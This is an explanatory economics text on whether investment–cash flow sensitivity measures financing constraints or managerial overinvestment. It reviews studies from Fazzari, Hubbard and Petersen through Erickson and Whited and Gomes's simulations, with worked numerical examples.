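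Kaplan and Zingales read each firm's annual report or regulatory filing for each year, including the letter to shareholders and the notes to the accounts. This gave them 719 firm-years, each covering one firm in one year. The later reports are more informative because, from 1977, US rules required managers to discuss openly whether they could pay for their plans.

Kaplan and Zingales put every firm-year into one of five categories. In the healthiest, firms had raised their dividends, bought back shares or told shareholders they had more cash than they would need for investment. In the worst, firms had broken the terms of their loans, lost their usual lenders or said that a shortage of money had forced them to cut investment. The healthiest category contained 54.5% of firm-years and the next healthiest 30.9%, so in about 85% of cases they found no sign that a lack of money limited investment.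 Only 2.6% of firm-years fell into the worst category. In the healthiest category, the median firm ended the year with cash and unused credit equal to 191% of its investment that year.

Managers may hide their firms' troubles. Kaplan and Zingales answered that managers could be held liable for doing so, and that few could keep it up for fifteen years. They also had a better check, since a financing constraint should lower a firm's investment whatever it does to the sensitivity. At the same q, firms' investment was lower by about 17% of their capital after years rated "likely constrained" than after the healthiest years. The ratings therefore seem to have captured real differences in financing constraints.

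They then ran the original regression on each group of firms:

| Condition over 1970–84 | Firms | Cash-flow coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Never constrained | 19 | 0.702 |
| Possibly constrained in some year | 8 | 0.180 |
| Likely or definitely constrained in some year | 22 | 0.340 |
| All | 49 | 0.395 |

The figure for all 49 firms is lower than the original 0.461, a difference Kaplan and Zingales attributed to their different measure of q. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the firms with the best access to funding.

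Hewlett-Packard was one of the 19 that were never constrained. In its 1982 annual report, it told shareholders that paying its own way "has not been a constraint on the company's growth". The weak economy had slowed its expansion, and its cash had piled up. Yet over the whole period, each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with $1.15 of extra investment. Treating a high sensitivity as a sign of constraint would have put Hewlett-Packard among the most constrained companies in the country.

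Kaplan and Zingales sorted again, using only each firm's condition in the previous year, because the original sorting could have produced this result. A firm that never invests more than it earns will have a high sensitivity and will also stay out of debt, so it will look unconstrained because of how it invests. With the new sorting, the coefficient was 0.41 after the healthiest years, 0.17 after "possibly constrained" years, and no more than 0.03 after the two worst kinds of year, so the order did not depend on information from later years.

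Kaplan and Zingales also found a problem that affects the 1988 result more than their own. Researchers divide the year's investment and cash flow by the capital a firm had at the start of the year. In a firm that is growing very fast, both ratios rise together, which pushes the coefficient towards 1. When they dropped the years in which sales grew by more than 30%, the never-constrained firms still had a higher coefficient (0.531) than the likely constrained ones (0.233). But the coefficient for all 49 firms fell to about 0.25, close to the 0.230 that Fazzari and colleagues had found for high-dividend firms. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from a few years of very fast growth. However, dropping those years also excludes the periods when a young firm probably needs outside money most.

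### How a richer firm can be more sensitive

Kaplan and Zingales also questioned the theory. Researchers compared groups of companies that all responded to cash and took the stronger response as a sign of the tighter constraint. That inference is valid only if sensitivity rises steadily as the constraint tightens.

In their model, a firm has internal funds W and invests I, so it has to raise E = I − W from outside. The investment returns F(I), and each further unit returns less than the one before. Every unit of money costs 1, and outside money also has an extra cost C(E), which rises faster the more the firm raises. The firm chooses I to maximize

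F(I) − C(I − W) − I

It should invest until the return on one more unit equals the full cost of raising it:

F1 = 1 + C1

Here F1 is the return on the next unit of investment and C1 is the extra cost of the next unit of outside money. To find the sensitivity, we ask how much I changes when W rises slightly:

dI/dW = C11/(C11 − F11)

C11 measures how quickly the extra cost of outside money rises, and F11, which is negative, measures how quickly the return on investment falls. A firm with one more dollar of its own can invest more, or it can invest the same amount and raise less from outside. If the return on further investment falls steeply, the firm will mostly raise less from outside, and its sensitivity will be low.

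For an example, let F = 2√I and C = E²/2. A firm that didn't need outside money would then invest 1. Other firms follow the rule 1/√I = 1 + I − W, which gives these results:

| Internal funds W | Raised from outside | Investment | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | 0.414 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.595 | 0.155 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Just under 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | 0.67 |
| More than 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

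The firm with 0.086 invests only half of what it should and is the most constrained of the four. But its investment is less sensitive to cash flow than that of the firm with almost enough money of its own, which is the most sensitive of the four. When the constrained firm receives another 0.01, it invests about 0.004 and uses the rest to cut its outside funding.

This result depends on the shape of F. If the return on each further unit fell in a straight line, with the same C, every firm that needed outside money would have the same sensitivity, however poor it was. Researchers therefore can't assume that poorer firms are more sensitive without knowing the shapes of F and C, which they usually don't. The model also doesn't predict that richer firms are more sensitive in general.

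It also does not explain Hewlett-Packard's sensitivity, because a firm with more than enough cash is in the bottom row of the table and should have a sensitivity of zero. Kaplan and Zingales acknowledged that they could not say why the healthiest firms relied so heavily on their own cash flow.

### The exchange in 2000

The two sides debated the matter again in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. In *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful*, Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (2000) argued that the model did not represent the method researchers used, and that Kaplan and Zingales had misjudged which firms were constrained and by how much. Kaplan and Zingales (2000) replied in the same issue with *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Are Not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints*.

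Fazzari and colleagues argued that the relevant theoretical comparison is between firms that face different costs for the same amount of outside money. If the extra cost rises more steeply for one firm than for another, and their returns on investment fall at the same rate, the first firm's investment should be more sensitive to cash flow. Kaplan and Zingales replied that a firm can also be more constrained because it has less cash, and that the 1988 study made this kind of comparison when it sorted firms by dividends. They added that a higher cost of outside money makes a firm invest less, which moves it to a point on its return curve where returns may fall faster.

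Each side is right for some curves. If marginal returns fall in a straight line, with F11 = −1, and the extra cost of outside money is kE², raising k from 0.5 to 2 increases the sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.8, as Fazzari and colleagues would expect. But if F = 2√I and the extra cost is kE + E², raising k from 0 to 1 lowers the sensitivity of a firm with no cash from 0.45 to 0.23. Here k adds the same amount to the cost of every unit of outside money, whereas Fazzari and colleagues had in mind a cost that climbs more steeply. Still, a little extra steepness would not reverse so large a fall. Kaplan and Zingales seem to have the stronger argument here, because the method requires the sensitivity to rise with the constraint in general, and they only had to show that it may not.

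Fazzari and colleagues objected to the classification because a firm with a lot of cash may be saving for fear that it won't be able to raise money later. Kaplan and Zingales agreed that a cash balance is ambiguous on its own, and said this was why they had read what managers wrote about it. They gave the example of Microsoft, which in 1997 earned $3.5 billion, spent $0.5 billion on capital, had no debt, paid no dividends and held almost $9 billion in cash. On Fazzari and colleagues' reasoning, its lack of dividends, its large cash balance and its investment–cash flow sensitivity of 0.53 for 1986–97 would all mark it as constrained.

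Fazzari and colleagues also thought that the 49 firms were too similar to rank, and that the "constrained" ones were in financial distress. A distressed firm may have to hand any extra cash to its lenders, and that alone would make its investment insensitive to cash flow. Kaplan and Zingales regarded distress as a severe form of constraint. They also pointed out that in the "possibly constrained" years, the median firm earned 4.2 times its interest bill, about the average for companies with an investment-grade BBB rating.

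Kaplan and Zingales report that Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen conceded that distressed firms probably have lower sensitivities than less constrained firms, and that the method had never had a solid theoretical basis. Kaplan and Zingales acknowledged that their own sample might be too uniform, and left the question of how often the pattern occurs to further evidence. Given these concessions, sensitivity could still rise with the constraint among firms that aren't in serious trouble, but firms can't be ranked by the coefficient alone, because a low one could belong to a firm with easy access to money or to a firm with almost none.

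### A larger sample and a U-shaped curve

Sean Cleary's *The Relationship Between Firm Investment and Financial Status* (1999) had by then tested the pattern on more than 1,300 firms. Cleary sorted firms by how likely they were to pay dividends and found, like Kaplan and Zingales, that the least constrained had the highest sensitivity. The larger sample makes it harder to blame the result on 49 unusual companies. Fazzari and colleagues suspected that financial distress affected this result too. Kaplan and Zingales replied that sensitivity was also fairly low for Cleary's partly constrained firms, which were clearly not distressed.

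Cleary, Povel and Raith (2007), in *The U-Shaped Investment Curve*, offered an explanation for the conflicting results. In their model, investment rises with internal funds when a firm has plenty, but when internal funds are very low, a further drop makes the firm invest more. They found strong support for this curve in a large set of company data.

The half of the curve where investment rises as internal funds fall comes from firms with negative internal funds, which have to cover a shortfall before they can invest. Investors will supply the money only if they expect to get it back. A firm that asks for more has to promise larger repayments, and a bigger project can bring in more revenue to make them. Beyond some point, this extra revenue matters more to the firm than the higher cost of borrowing, so it invests more as its shortfall grows.

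A regression that fits one straight line to such firms can be misleading. Suppose half the firms invest 50 cents more for each extra dollar of internal funds, and the other half invest 30 cents less. If their funds vary by similar amounts, the regression will give a coefficient of about 0.1, which makes investment appear to respond only weakly to cash even though every firm responds strongly.

This account works best for firms in severe financial trouble. It is less convincing for the eight "possibly constrained" firms in the 1997 study, which had the lowest coefficient but were about as healthy overall as the 19 that were never constrained. The low coefficient may be partly due to chance, though, because the group had only eight firms.

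Iona and Leonida (2024), in *Classes of homogeneous financing constraints and corporate investment*, report that most later studies still find a higher sensitivity in more constrained firms. They show that such findings depend heavily on where researchers divide the sample. With the same data and measure of constraint, the sensitivity can appear to rise or fall with the constraint, depending on whether researchers compare, say, the top and bottom 30% of firms or divide them into fifths. When Iona and Leonida estimated the dividing points from the data, the sensitivity first rose with the constraint, then levelled off, then fell, becoming negative for the most constrained firms.

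That shape could reconcile the two original studies. Fazzari and colleagues compared mature firms with growing ones and may have seen the rising part, while Kaplan and Zingales compared growing firms with one another and may have seen the falling part. But this explanation doesn't fully fit the 15 cases in which Kaplan and Zingales placed a firm in the healthiest category throughout a seven- or eight-year period. These firms could cover their interest about as easily as the high-dividend firms of the 1988 study, yet their coefficient was 0.779, compared with 0.230 for the high-dividend firms.

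### Empire building in cash-rich firms

Firms that could have invested more but chose not to are the most useful for testing overinvestment, because a lack of finance can't explain why their investment follows their cash flow. But this doesn't prove that their managers spend whatever they have.

Kaplan and Zingales doubted this for Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft, because the managers of both companies owned large stakes and would have borne much of the cost of any waste. They suspected instead that some managers may be too cautious, refusing to borrow or draw on savings even when doing so is cheap, either because of how their firms are organized or because they don't make the best decision. They had no direct evidence for this conjecture. Large stakes don't rule out empire building, since an owner-manager may enjoy running a bigger company enough to accept the loss.

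A cautious firm and an empire-building firm can have the same investment–cash flow sensitivity. Suppose two firms each have cash flow of 30 in a lean year and 70 in a good year. Both invest all of it, so both have a sensitivity of 1. The first could profitably invest 70 every year but won't borrow, so it invests 40 too little in the lean year. The second can profitably invest only 30 every year, so it invests 40 too much in the good year. Owners would want the first firm to borrow and the second to pay out more.

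Another, more ordinary explanation is that a firm's cash and investment opportunities can rise together, and q may not fully reflect the better opportunities. Kaplan and Zingales examined cases in which a firm's physical capital more than doubled in a year, and found that most followed a sudden surge in both demand and profits. They got similar results from a method that doesn't use q, which counts against this explanation, but they noted that the method might also fail to control for opportunities.

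A high coefficient in a cash-rich firm is therefore compatible with empire building but doesn't show it. Neither the 1988 study nor the 1997 study measured whether the extra investment earned the cost of capital. A self-expanding AI-run firm that put every dollar of cash flow into new capital would have a coefficient of 1, slightly less than Hewlett-Packard's. If it could borrow without limit, it would not need to wait for cash before expanding, and its coefficient might be close to zero.

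## Regressions that try to separate overinvestment from lack of finance

Economists have tried to distinguish firms that are short of finance from firms that waste cash by adding other measures to the regression, such as the returns on a firm's past investments or how many of its shares the managers own. Each measure relies on an assumption about which firms are likely to waste money, and some of these assumptions contradict one another.

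### Letting the sensitivity change with q

The simplest addition is the product of q and cash flow:

investment/K = a + b × q + c × (cash flow/K) + h × q × (cash flow/K) + error

The sensitivity is now c + h × q, so it can differ between firms with high and low q. If c is 0.5 and h is −0.1, a firm with a q of 1 invests 40 cents of each extra dollar of cash flow, and a firm with a q of 3 invests 20 cents.

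Vogt (1994), in *The Cash Flow/Investment Relationship*, used such a term to study US manufacturers. Degryse and de Jong (2001), in *Investment and Internal Finance*, explain the reasoning. If q measures the quality of a firm's projects, a lack of finance should matter most where q is high, because those firms have good projects that need funding. A positive h therefore points to a lack of finance. Waste should be worst where q is low, so a negative h points to overinvestment.

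Vogt found signs of both overinvestment and lack of finance. Overinvestment appeared most strongly in large firms that paid low dividends and invested in tangible assets. Lack of finance appeared in smaller low-dividend firms and in firms whose investments were less tangible, which makes sense if lenders prefer assets they can seize. These results complicate the use of dividends in the 1988 study by Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, since a firm may pay low dividends because it needs the money or because its managers want to keep it.

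Vogt's approach also relies on average q to measure opportunities, and a monopolist can have a high average q with nothing left worth building.

### Estimating marginal q from changes in market value

Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu (2004) tried to measure whether each firm's investment had been worth its cost. They used a formula that Dennis Mueller and Elizabeth Reardon published in 1993. Let M0 be the firm's market value at the start of a year, M1 its value at the end, I what it invested and d the rate at which its existing business loses value. Without the investment, the firm would have ended the year worth (1 − d)M0. If nothing else changed, the investment must account for the rest of M1, so

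marginal q = (M1 − (1 − d)M0)/I

Suppose a firm is worth 1,000, its existing business loses 10% of its value each year, it invests 200, and it ends the year worth 1,040. The existing business lost 100, so the investment added 140 and marginal q is 140/200, or 0.7. This is the same as the investment earning 70% of the cost of capital forever, or 7% if investors could get 10% elsewhere. Researchers don't need to know the cost of capital to calculate marginal q, because investors have already allowed for risk in the price they pay.

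Market value here includes debt as well as shares, and investment includes all the money the firm kept or raised, plus its spending on research and advertising. Cash left in the bank therefore counts as investment. This suits a test for retained capital because the ratio measures how much market value the firm gained for each dollar it retained, whether or not it spent the money on new assets.

One drawback is that the formula averages over everything a firm does in a year. If the firm in the opening example built both the good production line and the bad plant, its estimated marginal q would be 0.975, although the plant's was only 0.63. With a somewhat better production line, the estimate would have reached 1 and the test would have missed the overinvestment in the plant.

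The estimate is also sensitive to errors. If the firm worth 1,000 actually lost 16% of its value a year instead of 10%, its marginal q would be 1. If share prices rose for an unrelated reason and lifted its final value by 10%, to 1,144, the estimate would be 1.22. Gugler and colleagues therefore estimated a separate depreciation rate for each industry and allowed for shocks that hit a whole industry in a given year. They then averaged each firm's marginal q over the whole period, giving more weight to years when it invested more.

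Averaging the estimates over several years helps if investors correct their mistakes. Suppose they overvalue the firm by 100 at the end of the first year, so that its estimated marginal q is 1.2 instead of 0.7. In the second year it invests another 200 equally badly, and its price returns to the correct value of 1,076. The estimate for that year is 0.25, and the two-year average is 0.725, close to the true 0.7. But if the overvaluation lasts until the data end, the data include no later fall in price to offset it.

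Gugler and colleagues point out another bias, which arises when investors anticipate an investment. A firm that will earn 100 a year forever, with a cost of capital of 10%, is worth 1,000. If it surprises investors by putting 40 of one year's profit into a project that earns 8%, its value rises to 1,032, and the formula gives the correct marginal q of 0.8. If investors learned of the plan a year earlier, they would already have marked the firm down to about 993. The rise to 1,032 then gives a marginal q of 0.98, which hides nearly all of the waste.

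### Opposite predictions for the two groups

The sample covered 560 US firms from 1977 to 1996, excluding trade, finance and services. Average marginal q was below 1 for 393 of them and at least 1 for the other 167. The 393 firms had about twice the average sales of the others, but their sales grew by 2.4% a year, compared with 7.8% for the others. They also included four times as many oil companies, which fits Jensen's account of that industry. Their average q was 0.99, so a search for firms with an average q well below 1 would have missed many of them.

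Gugler and colleagues expected cash to raise investment in both groups, and they used average q to distinguish the reasons. Since marginal q already measures opportunities, they took average q, unlike Vogt, as a sign of how the market treats the firm. A high share price makes it cheaper for a firm short of finance to sell new shares, so its investment should depend less on cash and h should be negative. In a firm that overinvests, a high share price protects managers from a takeover and leaves them freer to spend the cash, so h should be positive.

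These signs are the reverse of Vogt's. Vogt took a negative h as evidence of overinvestment, but Gugler and colleagues took it as evidence of a lack of finance, so we can't interpret it until we decide what average q measures.

| | Marginal q of 1 or more | Marginal q below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 167 | 393 |
| Cash flow coefficient (c) | 0.298 | 0.153 |
| Cash flow × average q (h) | −0.049 | 0.021 |
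| Sensitivity when average q is 1 | 0.249 | 0.174 |
| Sensitivity when average q is 2 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| The same h for research spending | −0.026 | 0.059 |

Both signs were as predicted. When average q is 2, the two groups have almost the same sensitivity, so the coefficient on cash flow alone could not have separated them.

The evidence for overinvestment is weaker than it looks, though. In the group with marginal q below 1, raising average q from 1 to 2 adds only 2 cents of capital investment per dollar of cash, and the estimate of h is barely significant (t = 1.86). The estimate for research spending is much more significant (t = 6.3). The pattern is stronger among the group's large firms, where h for capital investment is 0.092.

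Gugler and colleagues then compared each firm only with itself in other years. For capital investment, h became insignificant in both groups. Firms with a high average q may spend cash more freely than other firms, but there was little sign that a given firm did so when its own share price rose. This fits poorly with the takeover explanation, because a rising share price should give managers more freedom. For research spending in the group below 1, the effect remained, at 0.046.

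If the takeover explanation is right, the hostile takeovers of the late 1980s should also have restrained managers. Gugler and colleagues found no change in the coefficients over time. But they assumed that any change would fade steadily over the period, so their test could have missed a few years of restraint in the middle. They also kept only firms with data for the whole period, which would leave out firms that raiders bought and absorbed.

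Cash flow may still have been a proxy for good opportunities in these regressions. Gugler and colleagues doubted this because cash flow and marginal q were only weakly correlated, at about 0.12. But their one-year marginal q had over ten times the variance of average q, and such a noisy measure would correlate weakly with almost anything. It may also have been a poor control for opportunities.

The division into 393 and 167 firms seems more informative than the coefficients, because it doesn't depend on interpreting the effect of cash. It suggests that most of these firms earned less than the cost of capital on the money they kept or raised. It doesn't show why, since a firm can have a marginal q below 1 because demand fell after it built a factory that made sense at the time.

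### Takeover defences in the Netherlands

Degryse and de Jong had a more direct measure of how well managers were protected from takeovers. They studied 132 listed Dutch firms from 1993 to 1998, many of which had strong legal defences. The law required 62% of them to adopt a "structured regime", which transferred some shareholder powers, including the choice of managers, to a supervisory board. And 63% had arrangements to issue preferred shares to a friendly party if someone tried to buy the company.

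In the third of firms with the lowest average q, each extra unit of cash flow was associated with 0.558 units of extra investment, compared with 0.161 in the other firms. Within the low-q group, sensitivity was higher in firms under the structured regime and in those with more takeover defences. We would expect this if protected managers spend cash that shareholders would rather receive. But investors may also pay less for shares that carry few rights, so the same defences could raise sensitivity by making outside finance more expensive.

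Debt, especially bank debt, lowered investment–cash flow sensitivity in low-q firms, while bank debt raised it in the other firms. This fits the idea that debt restrains managers who lack good projects and hinders managers who have them. But a low-q firm with heavy debts may also use extra cash to repay its lenders, whatever its managers would prefer.

The large gap between the two groups depends on where the sample is split. When Degryse and de Jong split the firms at the median q instead, the coefficients were 0.225 and 0.172, and the difference was not statistically significant. Using Vogt's method, they also estimated a slightly negative h, which was statistically insignificant.

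### A failed prediction in Scandinavia

Eklund (2008), in *Q-theory of Investment and Earnings Retentions*, applied Gugler and colleagues' method to 292 listed Scandinavian firms from 1998 to 2005. Among the 186 firms with a marginal q below 1, h should have been positive, but it was negative in all three versions of the regression, strongly so in one and close to zero in the other two. For firms short of finance, h was negative, as expected.

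Eklund found that each extra unit of retained earnings went with about one extra unit of investment in both groups. Eklund thought neither waste nor a lack of finance could explain so large an effect, and suggested that Scandinavian taxes and other institutions were responsible.

A simpler explanation is that Eklund defined investment as retained earnings plus new borrowing, new shares, research and advertising, so retained earnings are on both sides of the regression. If a firm earns an extra 10 and leaves it in the bank, its retained earnings and its measured investment both rise by 10. A coefficient near 1 means that firms didn't borrow less or issue fewer shares when they kept more profit, but it doesn't mean that they built more. Gugler and colleagues used a similar broad definition to estimate marginal q, but they used capital spending alone in the investment regression, so their much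 lower US coefficients are not comparable with Eklund's.

Marginal q barely helped to predict investment in Eklund's regressions. Eklund suggested that it may be a better measure of how past investments turned out than of future opportunities. That is a weakness in a control variable, but a test for waste depends mostly on measuring past results.

### Spending more than a model predicts

In 2006, the accounting researcher Scott Richardson used a different, two-step test. He first used a firm's growth prospects, past investment and other characteristics to predict how much it would invest in new assets, and counted any spending beyond the prediction as overinvestment. He then checked whether this excess rose with free cash flow, defined as the cash left after the firm had maintained its existing assets and paid for the predicted investment.

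Suppose a firm's operations bring in 150. It spends 130, of which 60 replaces worn-out assets, so its new investment is 70. If the model predicts new investment of 50, the firm has overinvested by 20 and its free cash flow is 40 (150 − 60 − 50). Richardson found that overinvestment was concentrated in firms with the most free cash flow, as Jensen's theory suggests.

This method compares firms with one another, not with the cost of capital. The regression makes the average excess investment zero, so the average would be zero even if every firm in the sample wasted half its money. The prediction also uses past investment, so a firm that overinvests every year raises its own predicted investment and shows less excess. A self-expanding AI-run firm might therefore look normal after a few years.

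The two quantities in the second step also contain the same error. If the firm in the example really had good projects that required 70 of investment, the model's estimate would be 20 too low. Its excess investment and its free cash flow would then both be overstated by 20, and across many firms such errors would make the two rise together even if no firm wasted money. Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of "Overinvestment of free cash flow"*, accepted Richardson's finding that investment follows cash too closely, but judged the evidence for why it does "not convincing".

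### Managers who own shares

Managers who own more of their firm bear more of the cost of any waste, so the overinvestment explanation predicts that sensitivity falls as their shareholdings rise.

Hadlock (1998), in *Ownership, Liquidity, and Investment*, found the opposite. The sensitivity of investment to cash flow rose sharply as insiders' holdings rose from zero, then levelled off, with some evidence of a slow decline after that. Degryse and de Jong report that the turning point was 5% of the shares.

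Hadlock argued that this is inconsistent with waste but fits a lack of finance. In the earlier example, investors undervalued a good firm so badly that it gave up 1.50 of real value for each 1 it raised. Managers who own shares would refuse to issue new ones at that price and would wait for cash. Managers with no shares might issue them anyway, because the existing shareholders would bear the loss, so the firm's investment would depend less on its cash.

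Hadlock's result is probably the best evidence against treating sensitivity as a sign of waste, but results from other samples don't fully match it. In Degryse and de Jong's Dutch data, managers' holdings raised the sensitivity of low-q firms and had no clear effect on the rest. Hadlock's explanation predicts an effect in firms with good projects. Degryse and de Jong suggest that managers with large stakes become hard to remove. Their data recorded only stakes of at least 5%, so they couldn't check the range in which Hadlock found the sharp rise in sensitivity.

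### Managers who believe in their projects

In 2005, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate proposed another explanation, that some chief executives overestimate what their projects will earn. These executives invest too much when the firm has enough cash, but hold back when cash is short because they don't want to sell shares they think investors undervalue. Their investment therefore follows cash flow even though they have no wish to build an empire and outside finance is fairly priced.

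A chief executive may believe that a plant will earn 12% when it will really earn 5%, and that the firm's shares are worth 150 when they sell for their true value of 100. This executive will spend a windfall on the plant, but without one won't issue shares to build it, because they seem underpriced. Giving the executive more shares or choosing a more loyal manager wouldn't help, because the executive already means to serve the owners. The owners would do better to limit the cash the executive can spend.

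A later study, *What is CEO Overconfidence?*, supports part of this account. Investment followed cash more closely in firms run by "Longholder" executives, who keep their stock options long after they could have cashed them in at a profit. The same was true of firms run by less able executives, so some of the effect may come from poor judgment more generally.

Hovakimian and Hovakimian (2005), in *Cash Flow Sensitivity of Investment*, measured how much investment rose and fell with cash flow at each of 7,176 US firms from 1985 to 2003. For each firm, they calculated average investment with extra weight on the years when cash flow was high, then subtracted the ordinary average. If a firm has cash flow of 30% of its capital in one year and 70% in the next, and invests all of it, the weighted average is 58% and the ordinary average is 50%. They counted a firm as sensitive if the difference was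 more than 5 percentage points, as it was for 3,007 firms.

The sensitive firms invested about twice as much in high-cash years as in low-cash years. After adjusting for differences in market-to-book ratios, they invested less than their industry peers in low-cash years and more in high-cash years. Over the whole period, they invested more than their peers. However, their sales also grew faster, and a firm can invest more than its peers while still earning at least its cost of capital.

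These firms' managers saved some cash in good years and used it to invest in lean ones. Hovakimian and Hovakimian thought empire building alone could hardly explain this, and overconfidence explained it better. But a manager who wants steady growth without asking investors for money would also save for lean years.

Sorting firms into two permanent groups will misclassify some of them if the same firm can underinvest in one year and overinvest in another. The indebted firm used earlier to illustrate Stulz's argument invested 80 over a lean year and a good one and added 93 of value. The method of Gugler and colleagues would therefore give it a marginal q of about 1.16 and class it as possibly short of finance. That would be correct for its lean years but wrong for its good years, in each of which it wasted 30.

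## Mismeasured q and simulated firms

A poor measure of q can inflate the cash-flow coefficient, and Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen suspected this had happened in their own results. Later researchers tried to measure the inflation, some by correcting q and others by running the same regression on simulated firms.

### How an error in q becomes an effect of cash

This example has a large number of firms, each with capital of 100 and run in its owners' interest. Under the investment rule derived earlier, each firm invests 10, plus 1 for every 0.1 by which its marginal q exceeds 1. Half of the firms have a strong existing business, which brings in cash flow of 20 instead of 10 and adds 0.4 to marginal q. Half of the strong firms and half of the weak ones have a promising new product, which also adds 0.4 to marginal q but doesn't earn anything yet. Marginal q is therefore 1.0 for a firm with neither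 advantage, 1.4 with one and 1.8 with both.

A researcher can see each firm's cash flow, but measures q with an error of 0.2, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. Three kinds of firm, all equally common, end up with a measured q of 1.6:

| Cash flow | True marginal q | Error | Measured q | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 18 |
| 20 | 1.4 | +0.2 | 1.6 | 14 |
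| 10 | 1.4 | +0.2 | 1.6 | 14 |

The firms with more cash invest 16 on average and the others invest 14. An extra 10 of cash goes with an extra 2 of investment at the same measured q, so the researcher gets a cash-flow coefficient of 0.20 even though the true effect is zero. A regression on all the firms gives the same 0.20 and gives q a coefficient of 0.05, half the true value of 0.10. This happens because, among firms with the same measured q, the ones with little cash are more likely to have an overstated q.

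Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, calls the first effect weight shifting and the second attenuation. A companion article, *The effects of q and cash flow on investment* (Abel, 2018), works out both for a model in which average q equals marginal q and firms have no trouble raising money. Adding noise to q makes the cash-flow coefficient positive, and larger for faster-growing firms. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen found the same pattern in 1988 and attributed it to costly outside finance.

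They had also hoped that errors in q would cancel out when they compared groups of firms, but the same error can affect two groups very differently. Suppose that in a second group a strong business raises cash flow only from 10 to 12, and everything else is as before. An extra 2 of cash flow now goes with an extra 2 of investment, so the coefficient is 1.0 instead of 0.20.

Wasteful investment can produce the same cash flow coefficient as measurement error in q. If the researcher measured q perfectly, but managers put 20 cents of every extra dollar of cash into projects they shouldn't build, the cash flow coefficient would again be 0.20. The coefficient on q would be 0.10 instead of 0.05, but the researcher couldn't use this difference to distinguish waste from error, because nobody knows in advance what the coefficient on q should be.

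### Erickson and Whited's correction

Erickson and Whited (2000), in *Measurement Error and the Relationship between Investment and q*, found a way to estimate the true effect of q without knowing any firm's error. They first removed from both investment and measured q whatever cash flow could predict. Call what remains y and x:

y = βη + u and x = η + e

Here η is the remaining part of true marginal q, β is its effect on investment, e is the error in q, and u stands for everything else that affects investment. An ordinary regression of y on x gives too low a value for β, because some of the variation in x is only error. But if the errors are independent of η and of each other, they drop out of two other averages:

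average of y²x = β² × (average of η³)

average of yx² = β × (average of η³)

Dividing the first average by the second gives β. For example, let η be 2 for a third of firms and −1 for the rest, so that the average of η³ is 2. If β is 0.1, the two averages are 0.02 and 0.2, and their ratio is 0.1. If the measurement error has the same variance as η, an ordinary regression would give 0.05.

The method requires η to be skewed, as it would be if a few firms had much better prospects than the rest. If η were symmetric, both averages would be zero and their ratio would be meaningless.

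Once β is known, the cash-flow coefficient follows from

c = (slope of investment on cash flow alone) − β × (slope of measured q on cash flow alone)

In the first group of imaginary firms, the two slopes are 0.4 and 4. With the true β of 0.10, c is zero, and with the mistaken β of 0.05, c is 0.20.

Erickson and Whited applied this correction to 737 US manufacturers from 1992 to 1995. They treated firms without a bond rating as likely to have trouble raising money, since rated firms have been through a good deal of public scrutiny. They estimated three versions of the correction, which differ in how many such averages they use.

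| | Firms with a bond rating | Firms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 278 | 459 |
| Cash-flow coefficient, ordinary regression | 0.392 | 0.074 |
| Corrected, version 1 | −0.041 | −0.089 |
| Corrected, version 2 | 0.105 | −0.060 |
| Corrected, version 3 | 0.100 | −0.023 |

None of the corrected figures differs significantly from zero. Only a little over 40% of the variation in measured q came from true marginal q. After the correction, q accounted for about 40% of the variation in investment, compared with about 22% for q and cash flow together in the ordinary regression.

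The ordinary regression also produced the Kaplan–Zingales pattern, with a higher coefficient for the rated firms, which had easier access to money. Erickson and Whited traced this to cash flow, which varied about three times as much among the unrated firms. The rated firms were like the second imaginary group, where small differences in cash went with large differences in prospects.

The result is stronger for the unrated firms than for the rated ones, where a search for waste would probably start. In the third version, the 95% confidence interval for the unrated firms' coefficient runs from about −0.12 to 0.08, so a large effect is unlikely. For rated firms it runs from about −0.08 to 0.28, so the corrected estimate is still consistent with managers putting a quarter of each extra dollar into new capital.

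The correction also compares different firms with one another. Most earlier studies compared each firm with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between firms. When Erickson and Whited compared firms with themselves, they found no sign that the data still had the skewness their method requires. They used a statistical test to check their other assumptions, but in simulations with violations large enough to matter, even the more powerful version of the test missed about half of them.

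Almeida, Campello and Galvao (2010), in *Measurement Errors in Investment Equations*, thought these problems were serious in practice because, on real company data, estimators of this type gave coefficients that changed a lot between specifications and made little economic sense. They preferred instrumental variables, which use other information, such as a firm's q in earlier years, to isolate the reliable part of its current q. But that works only if the old errors have gone away. If investors overrate a firm for five years, last year's q is too high for the same reason as this year's. In their reply, *Treating Measurement Error in Tobin's q*, Erickson and Whited (2012) concluded that all the remedies can work well when their assumptions hold and that all can be biased when they don't. The 2000 result is still good evidence that error could account for the whole cash-flow effect in one sample,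 but a researcher can't apply the correction mechanically to any set of accounts.

### Building firms whose motives are known

Researchers have to guess whether a real firm's manager is short of money or likes spending it, but in a simulation they decide this themselves. They specify what managers want, what outside money costs and how chance affects the firm, then have a computer work out the best decision in every situation. They use these decisions to generate years of artificial accounts and run the usual regression of investment on q and cash flow. If cash flow still predicts investment when the simulated firms have no financing constraints or waste, its coefficient isn't reliable evidence of either.

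Gomes (2001), in *Financing Investment*, modeled firms that maximize their market value and whose productivity varies randomly. In each period, a firm decides whether to stay in business, how much to invest and whether to raise outside money. Outside money costs extra in the main version, which leads 63% of firms to invest less, but not in another version. Gomes simulated about 1,200 firms over ten years, repeated this 1,000 times, and ran the regression on both the simulated firms and real US firms from 1979 to 1988. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in investment that the regression accounts for.

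| Firms | Cash-flow coefficient | R² with q alone | R² with q and cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real US firms | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Simulated, costly outside money | −2.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Simulated, no extra cost | −10.19 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Costly outside money, noisy q | 4.72 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| No extra cost, noisy q | −5.35 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

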